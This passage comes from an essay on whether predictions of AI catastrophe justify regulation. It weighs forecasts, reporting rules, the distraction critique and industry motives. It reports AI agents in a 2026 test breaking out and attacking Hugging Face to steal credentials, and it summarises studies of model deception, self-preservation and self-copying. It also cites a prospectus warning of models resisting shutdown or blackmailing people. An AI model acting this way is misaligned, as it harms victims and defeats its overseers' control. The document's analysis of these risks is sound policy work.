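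People who accept the argument disagree about how much it justifies. For Representative Yassamin Ansari and Bernie Sanders, experts' predictions are enough to justify prohibitions. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Ansari responded to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer in November 2026 by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders cited Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

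*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends the weaker claim that uncertainty about a danger justifies making companies produce information about it. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* describes David Krueger as believing that advanced AI threatens civilisation and that most governments underrate the danger, but a legislator can accept the paper's conclusion without sharing his fears.

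### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of human extinction by AI but not of everything people fear from the technology. Hacking, epidemics and industrial accidents all have long histories. Casper and colleagues add that a good safety record can mislead, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a one-in-ten chance of failing, nine successes would still happen 39 per cent of the time. But the engineers who warned against the last launch based their prediction partly on data. They had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, though they had no data about an explosion.

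Scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that nobody has observed. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI researchers have no comparable series of small cases and no comparable physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply to current AI and not to the systems people worry about. There are therefore no data on the catastrophe itself, but researchers can study the steps it would require, such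 as whether AI systems deceive the people testing them.

As for the third premise, extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can repeal an unnecessary rule. But some harms from a rule are irreversible too, since repeal does not help a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover. Legislators therefore face an evidence dilemma, because acting early and waiting can both do lasting damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this dilemma to rapid change in AI, the slow appearance of evidence about its risks, and companies' control of much of the relevant information.

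Together, the premises rule out waiting for a catastrophe, but they are compatible with waiting a year for better test results. They also don't establish how much confidence a particular prediction deserves.

### The case against the numbers

A well-known objection to basing policy on predictions of extinction comes from two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They made it in July 2024 in AI as Normal Technology, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer uses past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar cases. An astronomer can also use a reliable theory, but none exists for technological progress or government. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

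The judgments also vary widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, but a quarter of the specialists said 0.25 per cent or less and another quarter said 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent.

A forecaster's record can't settle which figure to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never publishes a figure below 1 per cent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent certain of having the better Brier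 score. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but only 38 of the tournament's questions have been settled so far.

The objection works against anyone who cites Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent as a measurement, but it is less effective against the weaker version of the argument. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides, since Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted, without data, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a footnote, they had placed the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

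By 2026 their case depended less on whether anyone could calculate the danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, they accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted but said that it needs a stronger justification than other policies. By their account, an intervention becomes more "extraordinary" if it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They prefer resilience, which means improving the ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever carries them out. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find and fix flaws in their software.

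Kapoor and Narayanan support this preference with the checkable claim that rivals match the most advanced AI systems within months. If so, restricting those systems gains little time. They also fear that temporary restrictions will become permanent powers, and cite the American government's past attempts to control the export of encryption software and to put a back door in it. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, so the episode is also evidence that governments can undo a mistaken precaution.

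Their essay is mostly about people who misuse AI. Better defences would also help against AI agents that attack on their own, because a hospital with secure software is harder for both people and AI to break into. These defences would help much less if the developer of a system could no longer correct it.

### Marginal risk and a high standard of proof

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what existing tools already make possible. Suppose eight out of a hundred novices can complete a dangerous task with a search engine and ten can complete it with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is two in a hundred, and a critic who blames it for all ten exaggerates its effect. Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, argued in 2024 that governments should understand AI's marginal risks relative to other computer systems before departing from existing rules, and that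 discussion of those risks was still largely hypothetical.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the idea to hacking. Long before language models, anyone could download programs that found software flaws better than people could, by feeding the software many unusual inputs. Defenders adopted these programs, and computer systems became safer as a result.

Marginal risk is a useful measure when people could already do the harm in another way. It is not much use for judging loss of control, because earlier tools such as search engines did not pursue goals against their owners' wishes. The marginal risk is then the whole risk, and Casado's condition requires an estimate of it that Narayanan and Kapoor believe nobody can supply. A government that followed his rule would never act on that danger, however serious it was. Casper and colleagues also note that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative,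 because a trial with today's chatbot cannot show how much risk next year's will add.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Fei-Fei Li, made a more moderate demand in a 2024 article. They wrote that policymakers who pursue "highly committal policy" should have strong evidence of the risks behind it. This would count against a ban or a strict licence based on weak evidence, but hardly against a requirement to report accidents. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's proposed milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. One was a classification of AI's risks, which already existed.

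They also found that five of the seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. These ties do not refute the argument, just as Altman's and Amodei's ties do not refute their warnings.

### Biased evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that waiting for evidence is not neutral, because the process that produces the evidence is biased. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Lawyers also advise companies to avoid written records of danger, because an engineer's email about a faulty design can help an opponent win in court. Harms that are hard to measure get less study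 as well. Researchers can easily stop a model from insulting a group of people, but the model may still associate the group with bad qualities in subtler ways.

On industry's influence, *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 per cent of their AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

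All this suggests that published research understates the harms, but some biases work in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who fear AI are more likely to go into forecasting or research on its dangers. An experiment in which a model lies to its testers also gets more attention than one in which nothing happens. These biases are a good reason to collect better evidence, but they don't justify trusting the most alarming prediction.

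Industries have often exploited demands for proof. Casper and colleagues print three statements that call for more evidence before governments act, and ask readers to guess where each came from. They come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart, but that proves little, because someone who rightly asks for more evidence would use much the same words.

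The tobacco companies were also denying evidence that existed. By 1965 several large studies had compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. There is no such evidence for extinction by AI. Hiscott concedes that, unlike the tobacco companies, leading figures in AI publicise the dangers of their own products. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* draws on the same history of tobacco and fossil fuels to warn against letting companies that talk about superintelligence shape their own regulation, so either side can use the precedent.

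The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting on a prediction. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage it. The United States banned most such uses in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who observe that the prediction led people to look for damage. Unlike predictions about superintelligence, this one was based on a chemical reaction that others could test in a laboratory. American manufacturers could also replace the gases fairly cheaply.

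### Rules that produce evidence

SB 53 is process regulation. Casper and colleagues contrast this with substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because the rule will produce some of the missing evidence.

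The paper lists fifteen objectives. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and keep a register of the most advanced models. Developers would report their own and outsiders' risk assessments, their security measures, their use of computing power and their shutdown procedures. They would also monitor models after release, report serious incidents and label content made by AI. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage empty paperwork. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen objectives, and Britain had fully adopted only one, the institute. No government had adopted the comparison in court.

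Critics may object that paperwork is expensive or leads to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded legislators. Their second answer is right in principle, but a register also gives officials a list of companies to control, which worries people like Kapoor and Narayanan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that reporting schemes are so new that their usefulness remains uncertain.

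Bommasani later moved closer to this position. In July 2025 he published a paper in *Science* with 19 co-authors, including Li and Narayanan. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. He and his co-authors want companies to disclose how they reduce risks, to let outsiders test models before release, and to publish the conditions of those tests. They also want legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith.

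Bommasani also pointed out that what counts as evidence depends on the subject. Health officials want randomised trials, while economic officials accept forecasts. A prediction can therefore be evidence. But central banks can judge a new forecast against decades of past ones, and nobody has such a record for predictions of AI catastrophes.

The same paper recommends if-then rules, in which governments agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. The newsletter Transformer describes the version that Holden Karnofsky and others developed for companies. If a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, for example, its developer would have to ensure that even determined users could not get such advice from it. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous and someone who doubts it can both agree to such a rule, because the doubter expects that it will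 never be triggered. The rule still depends on good tests, since a company with a poor test may never discover that its model has the dangerous capability.

The agreement extends well beyond these authors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on governments to make leading developers report information that would help scientists understand the risks. Kapoor also wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with *AI 2027* authors. Its abstract describes substantial agreement about the next few years and about policy priorities, despite fundamental disagreement about what comes later.

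The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and address them last. If the evidence stays unclear, Kapoor and Narayanan would let development continue while society strengthens its defences, but MIRI would stop development. Reporting rules will settle this disagreement only if the reports turn out to contain decisive evidence.

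### How likely must a catastrophe be?

The more a rule costs, the more evidence a government needs for it. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a rule costing C would avoid a share r of the expected loss. The rule saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth its cost if p is greater than C/(r × L). The figures below are invented, with L set at $10 trillion.

| Rule | Cost (C) | Share of loss avoided (r) | Probability needed |
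|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $0.2 billion | 0.05 | 0.04% |
| Testing with limits on release | $20 billion | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| A halt to development | $1 trillion | 0.9 | 11% |

If forecasts range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the reporting rule is worthwhile at every probability in that range and a halt is worthwhile at none. Only the testing rule depends on which forecast is right. A government could therefore adopt the reporting rule at once and devote its research to whether the probability is above or below 0.4 per cent, which decides whether to require testing.

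The reporting rule looks even better if we count its effect on later decisions. Suppose a legislator thinks there is one chance in fifty that the 10 per cent forecast is right, and otherwise believes the 0.1 per cent forecast. Her average estimate is about 0.3 per cent, so she rejects the testing rule. If the reports showed which forecast was right, she would adopt testing in the one case in fifty where it saves $500 billion and costs $20 billion. That information is worth a fiftieth of the $480 billion net saving, or $9.6 billion, which is 48 times what the reports cost. Real reports would only partly settle which forecast is right, but even a small part of that value would cover their cost.

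The case against a halt is more fragile, because it depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, a halt is worthwhile once the probability of the loss exceeds 1.1 per cent, so the case for it also depends on whose forecast is right. If the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any rule, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. On the other hand, a government that has already adopted the testing rule should ask only what a halt would add. With the original loss of $10 trillion, a halt would cost another $980 billion and avoid another 40 per cent of the loss, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 24.5 per cent.

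A second reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay raises a harder problem. The probability in the formula should be the risk without the rule. That is easy to define for an asteroid, where it means the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on keeping their systems under control even without a rule, because customers want products that obey them. Two forecasters who both say 5 per cent may be assuming different amounts of that work.

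The calculation therefore does not establish how large the risk is. But a government that rejects the reporting rule because of its cost is acting as though the probability were below 0.04 per cent, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give probabilities in their earlier Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, but still made predictions about how AI would develop.

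### Which evidence deserves most weight

The table ranks kinds of evidence about AI's dangers by how much reason each gives a sceptic to change her mind, with the strongest first.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | That a system did something harmful in the world | They are few, and concern existing systems |
| Controlled tests | That a system behaves in a certain way under stated conditions | The conditions are artificial |
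| Trends | How fast an ability has grown | Growth may slow, and ability is not harm |
| Expert surveys | What informed people believe and how far they disagree | Experts may share the same bias |
| Thought experiments | That an outcome is conceivable | They don't show how likely it is |

The best review of the controlled tests is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026). They graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that an uncontrollable system might have, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and applied outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence for it is weak, not that its probability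 is low.

The evidence for deception was the broadest, though it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns from their training text. Two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and the strongest study of whether models understand their own situation found evidence against this. No study applied well to the real world. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the modest conclusion does not suit his employer's campaign.

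Uuk and colleagues add that strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be unattainable, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to escape for real. They ask regulators to allow for this instead of applying one standard of proof to every risk. They are right that the lack of such evidence proves little, but it would be missing whether or not the danger was real, so its absence is no reason to raise the estimate of the risk either. Their study also covers only models released up to mid-2025, and tests of later models may give different results.

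A prediction based on a trend rests on measurements, though not of harm. The writer Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that machines will at some point surpass people. The trend supports the claim about GPT-6 better than the claim that machines will surpass people. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about AI's direction with a claim about its speed and scale. A sceptic can accept the claim about direction and still doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. Neither claim establishes that a more intelligent machine would be dangerous.

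Expert surveys rank lower still, partly because the numbers mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outside it almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing. An official who hears the figure should ask whether the expert means a literal probability or great uncertainty.

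Thought experiments rank last as evidence, but they can help researchers design tests. Although the one about the paperclip machine cannot show how likely a disaster is, it gave researchers a reason to check whether a system given a harmless task will do harmful things to complete it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an internal OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills led to a break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were involved and 700 joined the attack, according to Arnold and Llerena's *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*. The break-in lasted about four and a half days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the attackers stole internal credentials, but that Hugging Face had seen no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

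Hashim, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents are a wake-up call*, concludes that people seem to have no reliable way to restrain very powerful AI. Security specialists mostly read the incident differently. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor governance, and WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, blames people for failing to control the agents. Its correspondent adds that the attack was slow enough that someone could have stopped it. A commentator at The Dossier, a newsletter, goes further, writing that the public incidents of this kind all began with badly secured tests and that software has no desire for freedom.

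These explanations account for how the agents got out, but not for why they used their access to attack a company. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sensibly separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Better containment would have stopped the agents, but weak containment did not prompt them to break in. Warnings about long-term risk usually concern a machine that pursues its task too single-mindedly, and do not require one that wants freedom.

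The incident confirms that agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for, and that an experienced developer can fail to contain them. Both claims were largely predictions before July. The incident does not show that a future system would resist correction or that people could not recover from its actions. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, tightened access and informed the police, as a victim of human hackers would. The two sides dispute whether these steps would work against a far more capable system.

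The damage to Hugging Face is reason enough to require secure test environments, whatever a legislator believes about extinction. The break-in could also change a legislator's estimate of the long-term risk. Suppose such a break-in was twice as likely if the warnings about that risk are right as if they are wrong, since careless testing could have caused it either way. The odds of a catastrophe then double. A legislator who put the probability at 0.3 per cent should raise it to 0.6 and now support the testing rule in the invented example, while one who put it at 5 per cent should raise it to about 9.5 and still oppose a halt. The factor of two is a guess, and someone who thinks bad security explains the whole episode would choose a figure closer to one.

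Public debate did not weigh the evidence this way. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names two triggers for September's alarm, the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The break-in added a fact about what AI systems do. The resignation showed that one more insider was frightened, which adds little to the surveys.

Much of what outsiders know comes from researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent a week at OpenAI, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. Arnold and Llerena want a public agency with the power to investigate every such case. If the agency also counted tests that went wrong without causing harm, it could work out how many times agents escape per thousand tests, and whether that rate rises as models improve. Asteroid researchers started with the same kind of record, a long list of small impacts.

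## Do warnings about long-term risk distract from present harms or serve the companies?

Critics of the extinction debate raise two objections to the effects of warnings about AI, which someone could share while accepting every argument for taking the warnings seriously. The first, called the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to long-term risk reduces attention to present harms. The second is that warnings serve the AI companies, either by advertising their products or by winning rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Either could be true without the other. For example, a philosopher with nothing to sell might push discrimination off a summit's agenda, and a company might use a warning to promote its products without drawing attention away from other harms.

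### What the warnings might displace

The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints the core of a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. The editors thought the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also thought doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other communities out. Researchers have found it easiest to test a different claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

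Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender made a related charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that AI laboratories publish unreliable research that makes their systems look intelligent, that people who fear catastrophe cite it, and that regulators then worry about imaginary scenarios instead of wrongful arrests and faked pornography. Their example is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, but it is a weak one because the companies also promised to research bias, discrimination and privacy.

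Jack Stilgoe, quoted in Prospect, fears that regulators who prepare for a fantasy will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the extinction thesis mainly an "ideological distraction" from surveillance by companies and their control of computing power. *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, a September 2026 post on the American political site Talking Points Memo, argues instead that talk of extinction distracts from future disasters that would leave survivors.

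These critics worry that warnings might use up public concern, press coverage, money and legislators' time, among other things. Some of these are more limited than others. A person can worry about fraud and extinction on the same day, but a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions. In the online magazine Flux in 2023, a law professor noted that the signatories of the extinction statement had themselves used the word "priority", which implies that something else must wait. But that may not be another AI problem, since the time a parliament spends on superintelligence could come from a debate on fishing quotas.

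In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask whether each alleged effect of extinction warnings exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in this conclusion.

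### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

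Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
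| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably have P values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

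Six of the seven ratings rose, though only the first rise is clearly more than chance. The other, how serious people thought present harms would be, fell by 0.42. That drop is the best experimental evidence for the distraction hypothesis, and missing the significance threshold by 0.001 is no reason to ignore it. A better reason for doubt is that the June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, found a small rise. The published figures imply a margin of error for June from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 among those participants is very unlikely.

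The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. In May, half the participants were British, and each participant rated one statement about present harms. In June, all the participants were American and rated every statement. If the warnings made only British readers take present harms less seriously, the June experiment would not have detected this.

The paper's title says that warnings "do not distract". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risk does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

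The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which frightened people stop caring about smaller harms. They provide much less evidence about effects on budgets or parliaments. The control group read no headlines, so the experiments did not test what happens when extinction stories displace other coverage, as they do when an editor puts one on the front page. Participants also read the headlines only once, while real readers may see hundreds over several years. A minister may remain just as worried about biased software but still give the only free place in the legislative timetable to superintelligence because other governments are discussing it.

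### Press coverage and money

The evidence on press coverage is mostly impressions. Talking Points Memo described itself in September 2026 as "flooded" with articles about the threat of AI. Nobody seems to have checked whether stories about discrimination or fraud became rarer in the same weeks, though a researcher with a newspaper archive could count them.

The closest substitute is data on Google searches. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis that Grunewald posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, after that spring's warnings. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The analysis covered searches for fourteen topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Searches for eleven of them were higher after the warnings than in the months before, but interest in AI as a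 whole was also growing.

Grunewald therefore tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. For ten of the fourteen topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer for "AI ethics" and copyright. The calculation assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The data show no general loss of interest in present harms, but a modest loss would not be detectable in them.

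Grunewald also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants suggest that funding did not collapse, though foundations often decide on grants months in advance, and nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

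Long-term AI risk and present harms also mostly have different donors. If Open Philanthropy had never funded work on long-term AI risk, the money would probably have gone to its other causes, such as malaria or pandemic prevention, and not to a group like DAIR that works on present harms. The distraction hypothesis is more plausible for public money, because one government pays for both. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the alarm about AI in 2023, and when ministers gave it that name in February 2025, they said it would not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence of distraction. But ministers may have been influenced more by the new American administration's dislike of talk about biased AI than by fear of extinction, and the institute also took on a present harm, AI-generated images of child abuse.

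### Legislators' time

The 2023 Bletchley summit is the clearest case of limited time going to long-term risk. Of its four roundtables on the dangers of AI, three covered subjects related to catastrophe and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already working on bias and disinformation. This division of work is reasonable, since an escaped AI system would affect every country, while a biased hiring program falls under one country's employment law, but it only helps if the other bodies do that work.

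Lawmakers have paid more attention to present harms. Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most capable models. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and signed several bills on faked images and video. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish faked intimate images of people without their consent. Congress has passed no comparable law on superintelligence.

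Arvind Narayanan, who has criticised extinction forecasts for years, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought campaigners on safety and on present harms had helped each other in several cases, including Biden's executive order on AI, though they were reluctant to work together. One reason is that the same rule can serve both groups. The researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a duty to report incidents would cover both a chatbot that defames someone and an AI agent that escapes human control.

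None of this shows how much law on present harms would have passed without the warnings. The question barely applies in Britain, because Parliament has passed no general AI law on either present harms or long-term risk. UnHerd (2026) reports that in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law and take up little of Parliament's time.

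Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, offers a version of this argument that fits the British record better. He thinks technology companies encourage ethics centres and voluntary safety tests as alternatives to legislation, and he lists Sunak's summit as an example. On this view, the summit served as a substitute for legislation and did not divert legislators from one kind of harm to another.

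### Do warnings sell the product?

The law professor in Flux thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere but saw two ways it suited the industry. First, worrying about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing errors and bias or cutting energy use. Second, "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end the world sounds too important for any business to ignore. If so, one would expect companies to warn most loudly when they need money, to prefer talking about distant dangers over faults in their current products, and to avoid promises that cost them anything.

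The timing of recent warnings gives some support to the charge that they serve the companies. In September 2026, Benthall observed in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the warnings had returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. He also conceded that the fear was much older and had motivated many of the companies' founders. Sam Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in 2015, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. So a desire for sales cannot easily explain where the belief came from, though it might help explain how often executives repeat it.

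On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

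The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence about whether the company uses fear as advertising. American law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers have reason to include everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody accuses of using fear to attract buyers, had 50,400.

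The founders' letter in the same prospectus is better evidence, because no law required them to make its argument. According to Mint, Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that the company suggests it is the best placed to deal with them. New Humanist finds the same pattern in Musk, who feared in 2016 that Google DeepMind would create an AI dictatorship and now says that people can trust his own company to build superintelligence. Such warnings advertise the company's character more than the power of its product. The message to investors is that someone will build a dangerous machine and they should back the careful builder. This subtler version of the marketing charge fits the evidence well, but a sincere founder would say the same things.

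### Do warnings win rules that shut out rivals?

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI's competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research, which would give OpenAI a reason to want barriers. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argues that strict oversight favours companies with compliance departments. It quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, saying that people who warn of doom may be unintentionally helping the big companies.

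Regulation can favour large companies because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. A rule that cost every company $5 million a year would take less than 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $70 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by exempting small companies, so the easiest way to test the charge that warnings serve the large companies is to look at which rules those companies supported and who had to obey them.

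Altman's call for federal licences at a 2023 hearing best fits the charge that warnings serve the companies, though he also said there that rules should not slow down small start-ups. That same month he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union if the EU's AI law proved too burdensome, but he dropped the threat within days. By 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before a model's release, whereas a company that wanted licences to keep rivals out would have kept asking for them.

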